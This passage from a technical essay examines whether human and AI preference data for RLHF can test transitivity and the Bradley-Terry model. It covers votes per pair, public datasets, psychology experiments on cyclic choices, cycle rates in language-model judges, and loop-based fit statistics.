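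Preference datasets usually don't compare answers to different prompts, so the degrees of freedom can be counted separately for each prompt and then added. A dataset with 100,000 prompts and two answers to each has 100,000 compared pairs − 200,000 answers + 100,000 prompts = 0 degrees of freedom. The total would still be 0 after adding another million prompts with two answers each.

RLHF datasets usually contain too few comparisons to test the assumption that each answer has a score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that reward-model data often have only N/2 comparisons for N answers, whereas estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model can still fit such data badly because it computes its scores from the text, but the poor fit may be due to the network rather than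 the assumption that answers have scores.

Sun and colleagues also consider asking raters to compare answers to different prompts, which could create loops of comparisons that span prompts. A failed test would then be hard to interpret, because it might only mean that people can't judge a recipe against a proof on one scale. Standard RLHF doesn't need them to, since adding a constant to every score on one prompt doesn't change the ideal trained model.

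Tests of stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality also need loops. Testing independence of irrelevant alternatives instead requires that the same two answers appear in at least two different sets of options.

### Enough votes on each pair

A single vote gives little information about a choice probability. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that when Anthropic's researchers judged some of the pairs that their crowdworkers had judged, the two groups agreed only about 63 percent of the time. If both groups had the same tastes, they would agree at roughly this rate if raters split 75 to 25 on every pair, or if raters were unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. We need many votes on the same pair to tell these cases apart.

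How many depends on the size of the preference. The usual approximation for telling a probability p from an even split, at 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)².

For a 60 percent preference this gives 196 votes. A 70 percent preference needs about 49, and a 55 percent preference about 784.

Text datasets usually have between one and five votes per pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed several votes per pair and found four suitable public datasets, one of which used reward models as its raters. Of the other three, MultiPref has four votes per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five. In OpenAI's summarization data, most pairs have one vote, but 3,217 pairs have at least two and average 7.56. With five votes on a pair, even a unanimous vote can't reject an even split at the 5 percent level, because five coin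 flips would all match 6.25 percent of the time.

Raters also seem to agree more than they do when each pair gets only a few votes. If four raters flip coins, the more popular answer gets 69 percent of the votes on average. With seven or eight raters it gets about 65 percent, so the 84 percent average in OpenAI's pairs judged by several raters is more agreement than chance would produce.

Image datasets can have more votes per pair. In the main dataset described in *HPSv3* (2025), 9 to 19 people judged each pair. For training, however, only pairs on which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95 percent were kept. This filter may help a reward model, but it would invalidate a test of fit because it removes the pairs on which people disagree.

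A test on a loop has to combine several noisy estimates. Near an even split, the log-odds estimated from n votes have a variance of about 4/n, so the sum around a triangle with n votes on each pair has a standard error of about √(12/n). With 50 votes on each pair, the standard error is 0.49. With 1,000 votes on two of the pairs and five on the third, it is 0.90, even though the total rises from 150 votes to 2,005.

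Pairs with few comparisons can weaken a test because they add degrees of freedom but hardly any information. Singh and Davidov simulated numerical comparisons among 30 items, with one inconsistent triangle among pairs that had 20 comparisons each. Most other pairs had five or fewer. A test on all the pairs detected the inconsistency 11 percent of the time, while a test on only the pairs with at least ten comparisons detected it 68 percent of the time.

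Having many prompts can partly make up for having few votes on each. Under Bradley-Terry, independent single votes around a triangle form a cycle at most a quarter of the time, so a higher rate over thousands of triangles would count against the model. But this check misses many violations. In the earlier example with probabilities of 60, 60 and 95 percent, single votes form a cycle 17 percent of the time, which is below the 25 percent limit and close to the 15 percent that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts.

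The answers must also differ in ways that matter to raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation in the values they preferred in chatbot answers. The 21 language models tested mostly favoured secular values and self-expression in their answers. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, four answers sampled from one model included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards security and survival. Raters might disagree sharply about an answer of the missing kind, but votes on the sampled answers can't show it.

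### Rankings, ratings and choices of the best answer

Some developers save time by asking each rater to rank several answers. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, which nominally have three degrees of freedom. But six separate votes could come out in 64 ways, of which only 24 agree with some ranking and 40 contain a cycle. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has to reverse at least one of those preferences to give a ranking. Detecting such a cycle requires asking about each pair separately, preferably with other questions in between.

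Pooled rankings from different people can still test a common set of scores, as long as the test counts each ranking as one observation rather than six pairwise comparisons. Splitting rankings into pairs may also be a poor choice for training. *Beyond Pairwise* compared splitting with training on only the top and bottom answers and with training on the whole ranking. Splitting took much longer and gave the worst results.

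The volunteer project OpenAssistant also removed cycles that can arise when different people's rankings are combined. According to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), several people independently ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings using a voting rule called ranked pairs. The rule takes the majority preferences from strongest to weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle, so the merged ranking doesn't show whether the majority preferences were circular.

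Like rankings, ratings prevent one rater's implied votes from forming a cycle. If a rater gives answers A, B and C 5, 4 and 2 points, the implied votes are A over B, B over C and A over C. HelpSteer2's raters scored answers for helpfulness and other qualities. In the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt in place of human raters.

Large collections of online comments have this problem on a bigger scale. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million answer pairs on about 300,000 questions, or more than four per question on average. In SHP-2, one of its major sources, a comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later and still got a higher score. Every comment has one score, so these preferences are transitive by construction, and the data would pass a test of transitivity even if the readers' own preferences were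 circular.

Less obviously, Bradley-Terry also can't be tested when raters only pick the best of the same four answers, the format used in Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset. Suppose 100 raters choose A, B, C and D 40, 30, 20 and 10 times. If we count each choice as a win over the three other answers, A beats B by 40 to 30, B beats C by 30 to 20, and A beats C by 40 to 20. The odds multiply exactly as Bradley-Terry requires, since 4/3 × 3/2 = 2. This happens whatever the raters choose, because each answer has the same number of wins against every rival. Bradley-Terry would seem to pass a test with three degrees of freedom, even though no choices could have counted against it. Testing the model would require votes on smaller sets of the same answers.

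### Testing models instead of answers

Public leaderboards seem to solve both problems, because they treat each language model as one option. On Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,374,996 votes on 129 models. The votes covered 3,455 pairs of models, which gives an average of about 398 votes per pair and 3,455 − 129 + 1 = 3,327 degrees of freedom.

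The same formula applies to both models and answers. Anthropic's 2022 paper equates one point of reward-model score with about 174 points of Elo, the chess rating that leaderboards adopted. But a test on models checks whether each model has one overall strength, not whether answers to a given prompt have scores. The answer-level data behind the leaderboard are still sparse, with one vote on each pair of answers.

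Pooling votes across prompts can create misfit. In this example, Bradley-Terry holds exactly for each kind of prompt, but voters favour a different model for each kind.

| Prompts | Models, best first | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Writing | B, C, A | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics | C, A, B | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| All three in equal parts | none | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

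Pooling different kinds of prompts can produce a cycle that doesn't occur within any one kind, just as pooling different raters can. Such a cycle can also appear when the mix of prompts changes from one pair of models to the next.

Pooling can also hide misfit. Suppose that on half the prompts A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. On the other half, every preference is reversed. The pooled votes then split evenly on every pair, so equal scores for A, B and C fit them perfectly.

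A dataset should keep its ties, so that analysts can check whether their treatment of ties affects the result. Ties made up 20.4 percent of the Arena votes, and analysts have either dropped them or counted each as half a win for each side. If A wins 40 percent of votes, B wins 20 percent and the rest are ties, A's share is 67 percent with ties dropped and 60 percent with ties split. Dropping ties is harmless under a model that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, because the remaining votes follow Bradley-Terry exactly, but they don't follow it under the Rao-Kupper model, in which people declare a tie when the scores are too close to tell apart. Both models use a single number to set how common ties are, and Ameli and colleagues found that both missed the observed ties by more than 10 percent.

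### What the public datasets allow

The last column of the table covers tests that compare answers to the same prompt, unless it mentions models.

| Dataset | Answers per prompt | Votes | Raters identified | Ties | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 2 | 1 per pair | No | None; weakest preferences dropped | Nothing about scores |
| OpenAI summarization | 2 or more | Mostly 1 per pair; average 7.56 on 3,217 pairs | Yes | No | Rater agreement; scores only where pairs form loops |
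| OpenAssistant | Several | Several rankings, merged into one | No | No | Nothing once merged |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 1 set of AI ratings | One AI rater | Equal ratings | Nothing about scores |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | 3 to 5 ratings per answer | No | Equal ratings | Rater agreement |
| MultiPref | Usually 1 or 2 pairs | 4 per pair | Yes | Yes | Rater agreement and differences |
| PRISM | Up to 4 | 1 rater per prompt | Yes | Equal ratings | Rater differences across prompts |
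| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 1 per pair; about 398 per pair of models | In some releases | 20.4 percent | Scores of models |
| Community Alignment | 4 | 1 choice per rater; 10 or more raters on 2,582 prompts | Yes | No | Rater agreement and differences |
| LFQA-HP-1M | 2 or more | Many inferred from comment scores | No | No | Little, as inferred votes can't form cycles |
| Arena Webdev | 2 | 1 per pair | No | Removed | Scores of models, if votes per pair suffice |

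HH-RLHF's conversations contain about four comparisons each, but these comparisons don't form loops. The chosen answer becomes part of the conversation, so the next two answers respond to a new prompt and have no link to the old pair. Roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80 percent of the data at one stage, so without rater identities, nobody can tell a widespread pattern from the habits of a few raters.

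MultiPref records much more about its raters. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that every pair received two votes from experts and two from crowdworkers, drawn from a pool of 227 people, and that each vote included the strength of the preference. The version in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* has 9,413 pairs on 5,323 prompts. A loop requires at least three pairs on the same prompt, so most prompts can't contain one.

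OpenAI's summaries that were judged multiple times may come closest to meeting the requirements for a test of scores. They average about two pairs per post, so some posts could contain a triangle. But with 7.56 votes per pair, the sum of the log-odds around a triangle would have to differ from zero by about 2.5 to be significant, which is roughly the difference between even odds and odds of 12 to 1.

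Newer releases have generally not moved toward collecting several votes per pair. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces Arena Webdev Preferences, which contains 6,858 votes on pairs of complete websites. Users spent between one and ten minutes trying out the sites, which probably makes each vote better informed, but each pair still has only one vote.

Checking whether a rater is consistent takes a different kind of repetition. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) call for datasets that show raters the same item in different sessions, include equivalent items worded differently, randomize presentation order and identify the raters. None of the datasets in the table seems to have planned repeats of the same pair for the same person.

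A developer could collect suitable data at modest cost because a test doesn't need every prompt. Three answers to each of 100 prompts, with 50 votes on every pair, would take 15,000 votes, less than a tenth of the 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF. Fifty votes per pair can expose a large error for a single prompt, and adding up the test statistics over all 100 prompts would reveal smaller errors if they were common.

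## Transitivity: telling real cycles from noise

Once raters have compared every pair among three answers, we can check whether their votes form a cycle. But cycles also arise by chance among people whose preferences are transitive. Psychologists have argued since 1969 about how to tell chance cycles from real ones, and the same problem now arises with language models that judge other models' answers.

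### Counting cyclic triads

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count cycles without looking at every triple. Suppose one judge compares every pair of n options once, and option i wins a(i) of its comparisons. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two. In a cyclic triad, none does. Option i beats both others in a(i)(a(i) − 1)/2 triples, so subtracting all of these from the number of triples leaves the number of cyclic triads:

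d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ a(i)(a(i) − 1)/2.

If five answers win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, then d = 10 − (6 + 1 + 1) = 2. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence puts this number on a scale from 1, for no cycles, to 0, for as many as possible:

ζ = 1 − d/d(max), where d(max) is (n³ − n)/24 for odd n and (n³ − 4n)/24 for even n.

Five answers can form at most five cyclic triads, so here ζ = 0.6, only slightly better than the average of 0.5 for random choices. Random choices make a quarter of all triads cyclic on average, so with 50 answers their average ζ is only 0.06.

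A cycle rate therefore means little without a noise baseline. Suppose we collect one independent vote on each pair in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, where p(1,2) = 0.7, p(2,3) = 0.6 and p(1,3) = 0.778. The cycle "1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1" has probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.222 = 0.093, and the reverse cycle has probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.778 = 0.093. The votes form a cycle 18.7 percent of the time even though the model holds exactly. If every vote were a coin flip, they would form one 25 percent of the time.

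If Bradley-Terry holds and votes are independent, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely. A large imbalance between them is therefore evidence against that model, but not evidence of cyclic preferences. In the earlier example of an answer and its copy with a typo, the probabilities were 0.95, 0.50 and 0.52, so one cycle appears 23 percent of the time and its reverse 1 percent, even though the majority preferences agree with a ranking.

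The cycle rate also depends on which raters judge which pairs. In the earlier example, three equal groups of raters have consistent rankings that produce a circular majority. The votes never form a cycle if one rater judges all three pairs, but they form one a third of the time if a different rater judges each pair, even though the choice probabilities are the same.

Collecting more votes and taking the majority on each pair helps only when raters tend to favor one item over the other. If they split evenly on every pair, the majorities among any three items form a cycle a quarter of the time, whether each pair has 3 votes or 3,001.

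Counting cycles can also exaggerate a small inconsistency. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine 102 options numbered 0 to 101, and a person who always prefers the larger number, with one exception. If the person prefers 0 to 2, there is one cycle. If the person instead prefers 0 to 101, there are 100, because every number in between completes a cycle. In both cases, reversing a single choice would make the person consistent.

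### Tversky's gambles

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce real cycles using five gambles, each of which paid either a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Participants saw each gamble's chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel. Neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to win, so a person might go by the prize and choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in chances between a and e is easy to see, so the same person might choose e over a. This rule of ignoring one attribute unless the difference is large enough to notice is called a lexicographic semiorder, and it leads to a cycle.

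Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices. Each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other choices in between so that they wouldn't repeat a remembered answer. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time, so his test of consistency was weak stochastic transitivity. He concluded that some people's preferences were intransitive.

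Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed Tversky's data in 1985 and found that only one participant's violation of transitivity was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis. A Bayesian comparison of several models in 2005 again favoured Tversky's conclusion, but it did not include a model based on a mix of transitive rankings.

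### Testing for a mix of rankings

In 2011, Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether choices fit a mix of rankings. They applied broad random utility to one person at a time, which for five gambles means testing 20 triangle inequalities.

Their method, order-constrained inference, works much like Kitamura and Stoye's test. The probabilities that satisfy all 20 inequalities form a region with flat sides, and the model fits perfectly if a person's observed proportions fall inside that region. If they fall outside, the likelihood-ratio statistic, G², compares them with the point in the region that makes the data most probable.

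Here too, the ordinary chi-square threshold is wrong. Suppose the true probabilities lie on one boundary of the region, far from any corner. About half of all samples then fall inside the region, where G² is zero, and the rest fall outside, where G² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. One of Tversky's participants violated a single inequality, with G² = 0.71. A chi-square variable exceeds 0.71 about 40 percent of the time, but only half of samples fall outside the region, so the p-value is 0.20. Near a corner, the right distribution is a weighted mix of several chi-squares, with weights that depend on how the boundaries meet.

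The data from six of Tversky's eight participants fell outside the region, but only one participant's did so significantly. Another participant's data violated six inequalities, but the p-value was 0.34 because all six violations were small.

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They updated the prizes for inflation and added two new sets of gambles, for a total of 54 tests. Two of these rejected a mix of rankings, about as many as expected by chance at the 5 percent level. But both came from the same student, who may really have had cyclic preferences.

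The number of cyclic triads was a poor predictor of which data sets failed the test. Each data set held one student's choices on one set of gambles and contained 200 triples. The two data sets that failed had 29 and 46 cyclic triads, but six others had between 30 and 49 and fitted the model perfectly.

To estimate the test's power, Regenwetter and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from outside the region. With 20 choices per pair, the test rejected 76.6 percent of them. But this simulation doesn't cover people with cyclic preferences whose choice probabilities fall inside the region.

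### Birnbaum's objection

Michael Birnbaum showed that such people are easy to construct. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) compares imaginary people who choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C in each of 100 rounds. This table shows two of them.

| Choices in one round | Rounds for person 1 | Rounds for person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 33 | 0 |
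| A over B, C over B, C over A | 33 | 0 |
| B over A, B over C, C over A | 34 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A (cycle) | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C (cycle) | 0 | 34 |

Person 1's choices are transitive in every round, and person 2's in none. Yet both people choose A over B in about two thirds of rounds, and likewise B over C and C over A. Their choice proportions are therefore almost identical, and both sets satisfy the triangle inequality. A test that uses only the totals for each pair cannot tell these people apart, however many votes there are, because they differ only in which choices occur together in a round.

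Regenwetter and colleagues' test uses only the totals because it assumes that a person's choices are independent, even when the same pair comes up again. Birnbaum found evidence against this assumption in their data. For 15 of the 18 students, answers in two rounds were less alike the further apart the rounds were, with a median correlation of −0.58 between agreement and distance. If the choices were independent, distance should make no difference. The students' preferences seem to have drifted during the experiment.

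Despite this disagreement over method, Birnbaum agreed there was little evidence for the kind of cycle Tversky had reported. One of the 18 students was a possible exception, choosing a over b 90 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent and c over d 80 percent, but d over a 80 percent. These percentages add up to 335, but a mix of rankings allows at most 300, because each ranking can produce at most three of the four choices. The full test on all five gambles nevertheless gave a p-value of 0.09, and Birnbaum left open whether the cycle was real.

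### Estimating errors from repeated questions

Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model. It assumes that a person has fixed true preferences during a short session but sometimes gives the wrong answer, for instance by misreading an option or pressing the wrong button. These preferences may be cyclic and may change between sessions.

Researchers can estimate the error rate by asking the same question twice in a session. If a person errs independently with probability e each time, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever option the person truly prefers. In one experiment that Birnbaum reanalyzed, 327 people chose twice between the same two gambles, and 71 switched. Solving 2e(1 − e) = 71/327 gives an error rate of about 12 percent.

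Three items form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of true preferences, two of them cyclic. Each pair has its own error rate. Asking about every pair twice produces 64 possible patterns of answers, which is enough to estimate how common each true pattern is. Transitivity is the special case in which both cyclic patterns have probability zero. A likelihood-ratio test with two degrees of freedom compares this case with the general model.

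The method works because errors seldom produce the same cycle twice. Suppose the error rate for every choice is 10 percent. A person whose true ranking is one reversal away from a cycle will show that cycle 8.1 percent of the time in one set of three answers, but only 0.7 percent of the time in two sets in a row. A person with truly cyclic preferences will show their cycle in both sets 53 percent of the time.

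Errors can also make consistent people violate the triangle inequality. If someone always prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but errs 10 percent of the time on those two pairs and 30 percent of the time on X against Z, the probabilities of choosing X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2. A violation therefore rules out a pure mix of rankings, but not consistent preferences with errors that are more common on some pairs.

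*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) applied the model to gambles designed to elicit cyclic preferences. In each gamble, the color of a marble determines the prize, and the three colors are equally likely.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

Gamble X pays more than gamble Y on two colors out of three, Y pays more than gamble Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will choose in a cycle. Students faced four sets of gambles like this one and answered each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Birnbaum excluded two students who answered more or less at random and analyzed the remaining 22.

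Seven of the 22 participants showed statistically significant cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Three followed the cycle just described, one of them almost throughout, and the other four followed the reverse. Three of the seven satisfied the triangle inequality on every set of gambles. One of these three settled on the same cycle for all four sets in the last eight sessions, but that person's sums over the whole experiment were between 1.52 and 1.78, below the limit of 2.

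This is good evidence that some people sometimes have cyclic preferences, but it doesn't show that such preferences are common. Birnbaum chose these gambles because they had produced the most cycles in an earlier study. He estimated that 14 percent of true preference patterns were cyclic, but the figure was about 3 percent when 220 other students faced the same gambles in two sessions. The true-and-error model also fitted badly for three of the 22 students, including the one who settled on a cycle late in the experiment.

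### Using response times

Another way to separate preferences from noise is to measure how long people take to choose, as *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) does. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close.

In this model, a person has a strength of preference v(x,y) for x over y. It need not come from scores for the individual options, so preferences can be cyclic. Each choice adds noise to v(x,y) that averages zero but may be asymmetric. The person chooses x if the total is positive and y if it is negative, and chooses faster the further the total is from zero.

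When noise is lopsided, the option a person chooses more often may not be the one they prefer. They could choose x 60 percent of the time by small margins and y 40 percent of the time by large ones, and so prefer y on average. Response times can rule this out if people choose faster when the margin is larger. Suppose the person chooses x more often than y within any time limit we set. Then, for a margin of any size, x wins by at least that much more often than y does, so the average margin favors x and the person truly prefers x. If this holds for every pair in a cycle, noise cannot explain the cycle under these assumptions.

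Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. When response times revealed every preference in a loop of options, the loop was truly cyclic 19 percent of the time in one experiment and 14 percent in the other.

These results depend on the link between decision speed and strength of preference. If the adviser who always chose the meeting place nearest to her classroom took equally long over every choice, the method would report a cycle, although she never had cyclic preferences. The link is probably even weaker for votes on long chatbot answers, where raters spend much of their time reading.

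### Cycles in language-model judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and a model can judge every pair as many times as an experiment requires. Jahan and colleagues had three models compare answers to questions from their LFQA-HP-1M dataset and took the majority verdict from three runs for each pair. GPT-4o's judgments were cyclic in 4.7 percent of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3 percent.

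These rates are hard to interpret. The researchers don't report how many triples they tested, so we can't work out the margins of error. They also describe a triple as untestable if one answer has won both its comparisons, since the remaining comparison can't complete a cycle. If they left such triples out of the total, the cycle rate expected from coin flips would rise from 25 percent to as much as 50 percent.

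A preference for whichever answer comes first could also produce cycles. A judge that always picks the first answer will choose A from "A or B", B from "B or C" and C from "C or A". Jahan and colleagues found that swapping the order lowered the accuracy of Gemini-2.5 and Llama-4 by about two percentage points but hardly affected GPT-4o, which also had the fewest cycles.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reduced this problem by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the judge's probabilities. They studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were cyclic on 4 to 8 percent of instructions. These cycles were most common when the three models being compared were similar in quality, which is consistent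 with many cycles coming from close calls. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, produced cycles on 21 to 23 percent of instructions, regardless of how much the models differed in quality.

Counting cycles doesn't measure how severe each one is. If a judge is certain that A beats B and B beats C, the count is the same whether the probability of A over C is 0.49 or zero. Xu and colleagues therefore also used a continuous measure, soft non-transitivity deviation. For each pair in a triple, they predicted the judge's probability from the other two pairs by adding log-odds, as Bradley-Terry requires, and measured how far the prediction was from the actual probability. The average deviation was between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

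Despite its name, this deviation measures departures from Bradley-Terry, not from transitivity. A judge with probabilities of 0.7 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.9 for A over C satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity, but the deviation is above zero because Bradley-Terry predicts 0.778 for A over C.

The cycles on single instructions largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over the whole benchmark. GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences among 20 models contained no cycles. But rankings still depended on the baseline. GPT-4o ranked above an older version of GPT-4 when the baseline was Llama-3-70B, and below it when the baseline was Claude 3 Opus.

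### The strong-transitivity deficit

Neither study of AI judges compared its cycle rates with what noise alone would produce. Chawla and colleagues did, using strong stochastic transitivity, which every independent-noise model implies. They gave seven open-weight language models 50 items in each of four tasks. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people, or which isotope had the longer half-life.

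Their statistic, the deficit, starts by ordering the items by average win rate. For every triple i, j, k in that order, it measures how far p(i,k) falls short of the larger of the other two probabilities, and then averages over triples:

D = average of max(max(p(i,j), p(j,k)) − p(i,k), 0).

If the first two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, a p(i,k) of 0.5 adds a deficit of 0.2, and a p(i,k) of 0.9 adds nothing. Sampling noise alone makes D positive, because chance surpluses don't cancel chance shortfalls.

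The null hypothesis must therefore predict how large D would be by chance. Chawla and colleagues assume that the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the gap between their average win rates, and never falls as the gap grows. They fit this relationship without assuming a particular curve, then use the fitted probabilities to generate 1,000 artificial datasets with the same number of comparisons on each pair as the real data. The p-value is the share of these datasets with a deficit at least as large as the real one.

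This null is only an approximation, because average win rates are not Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose 48 of the 50 items have a score of 0 and the other two have scores of 7 and 5. The top item beats the second 88 percent of the time, but their average win rates differ by only two percentage points, since both beat nearly everything else. Two middling items with the same difference in average win rate would be almost evenly matched. Bradley-Terry data can therefore differ from the null, so the p-values are not exact.

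The test rejected the null for nearly every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations also occurred on factual questions, where they sometimes clustered around particular items. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, 13.8 percent of triples involving Denver violated strong transitivity, against 5.7 percent overall.

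Pooling different wordings of a question could create such violations, just as pooling different raters can. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations. Every result remained significant at the 5 percent level. The typical excess over the null ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is too small to matter in practice, to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. In the latter case, probabilities typically fell short by about nine percentage points more than noise would predict.

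However, holding the order fixed doesn't remove a bias toward the first answer. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers with probability 0.60. Answers 1 and 2 are equally good, and answer 3 would beat either of them with probability 0.55 if order had no effect. If the lower-numbered answer always comes first, the judge chooses 1 over 2 with probability 0.60 and either of them over 3 with probability 0.55. Strong transitivity requires a probability of at least 0.60 for 1 over 3, so this judge has a deficit of 0.05 even though its preferences aren't cyclic.

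The pooled data average the two orders, which cancels a constant order bias, but they also mix four wordings. Averaging the orders within each wording would control for both. Order and wording seem unlikely to explain the largest deficits, but the fixed-order results alone don't rule them out.

### Human votes on chatbot answers

The cycle rates above come from psychology experiments in which people chose between gambles and from studies of chatbot answers that used AI judges. None comes from human votes on language-model answers, and few public datasets of such votes could be used to calculate one.

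If someone did measure a cycle rate in such votes, only a high rate would be surprising. Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers about as often as we would expect if raters split 75 to 25 on a typical pair. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds and raters prefer answer A to B, and B to C, by that margin. One independent vote on each pair then produces a cycle 11 percent of the time. If B and C are equally good and A beats each of them 75 to 25, the rate is 19 percent. Both figures fall within the range of the AI judges' rates.

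A better measurement would have each rater judge all three pairs twice in one session, with the order reversed the second time and other questions in between. That takes six votes per rater on each prompt. It would show whether raters repeat their cycles, which more single votes from different people could not show.

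## Additive scores: testing the Bradley-Terry model itself

Votes can be transitive and still contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because the model constrains the strength of preferences as well as their direction. Suppose raters choose answer 1 over 2 with probability 0.7, 2 over 3 with probability 0.6, and 1 over 3 with probability 0.6. The majorities agree with the ranking 1, 2, 3, and an earlier example showed that a mix of rankings reproduces all three probabilities. But given the first two probabilities, Bradley-Terry requires the third to be 0.778.

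### The loop condition

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds L(i,j) sum to zero around any loop of comparisons. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, we can give one answer a score of zero and score every other answer by adding up the log-odds along a path from it to the first. Two paths between the same answers form a loop, so they give the same score, and the scores reproduce all the log-odds. The loop condition is therefore equivalent to Bradley-Terry for votes on pairs.

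Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product rule:

p(1,2) × p(2,3) × p(3,1) = p(2,1) × p(3,2) × p(1,3).

The left side is the chance that three independent votes form a cycle in one direction, and the right side is the chance of the reverse cycle. In the example these are 0.168 and 0.072, so one cycle would appear more than twice as often as the other. The log-odds show the same discrepancy:

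L(1,2) + L(2,3) + L(3,1) = 0.847 + 0.405 − 0.405 = 0.847.

To test whether this sum differs from zero, we need its standard error. A log-odds estimated from n votes has a variance of about 1/(n p(1 − p)), so with n votes on every pair,

z = 0.847 / √[(1/0.21 + 1/0.24 + 1/0.24)/n] ≈ 0.234 √n.

If the observed shares match the true probabilities, 100 votes per pair give z = 2.34 and a p-value of 0.019, which is enough to reject the model. Five votes per pair give z = 0.52, which is too small to reject it. Real samples vary, so even with 100 votes per pair the test would detect this violation only about 65 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes about 143 votes per pair.

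The formula also fails when pairs have few votes. With five votes per pair, there is a 31 percent chance that at least one pair gets a unanimous vote, which makes its estimated log-odds infinite. Analysts can add half a vote to each side or compare the votes with the fitted probabilities instead.

### Testing every loop at once

Two standard statistics make that comparison for a whole dataset. One is the likelihood-ratio statistic against the saturated model, also known as the deviance. The other is Pearson's statistic,

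X² = Σ n(i,j) × [observed share − p̂(i,j)]² / [p̂(i,j)(1 − p̂(i,j))], taken over all compared pairs,

where n(i,j) is the number of votes on the pair and p̂(i,j) is the probability under the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. With plenty of votes on each pair, both follow the same chi-square distribution if the model is true, with one degree of freedom for each independent loop.

In the example with 100 votes per pair, the best-fitting probabilities are 0.634, 0.534 and 0.666, which differ from the observed shares by about 0.066 each. The deviance is 5.54, Pearson's statistic is 5.53 and the square of z is 5.48. All three exceed the threshold of 3.84.

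The statistics also agree on real data. Bradley's taste test of four versions of a product contains two independent loops, one through versions 1, 2 and 3 and one through versions 1, 2 and 4. The log-odds around them sum to 0.56 and 0.46, with standard errors of 0.47 and 0.48. Combining the two sums, accounting for the pair they share, gives a statistic of 1.99, compared with 2.00 for Pearson's statistic and 2.02 for the deviance that Bradley reported.

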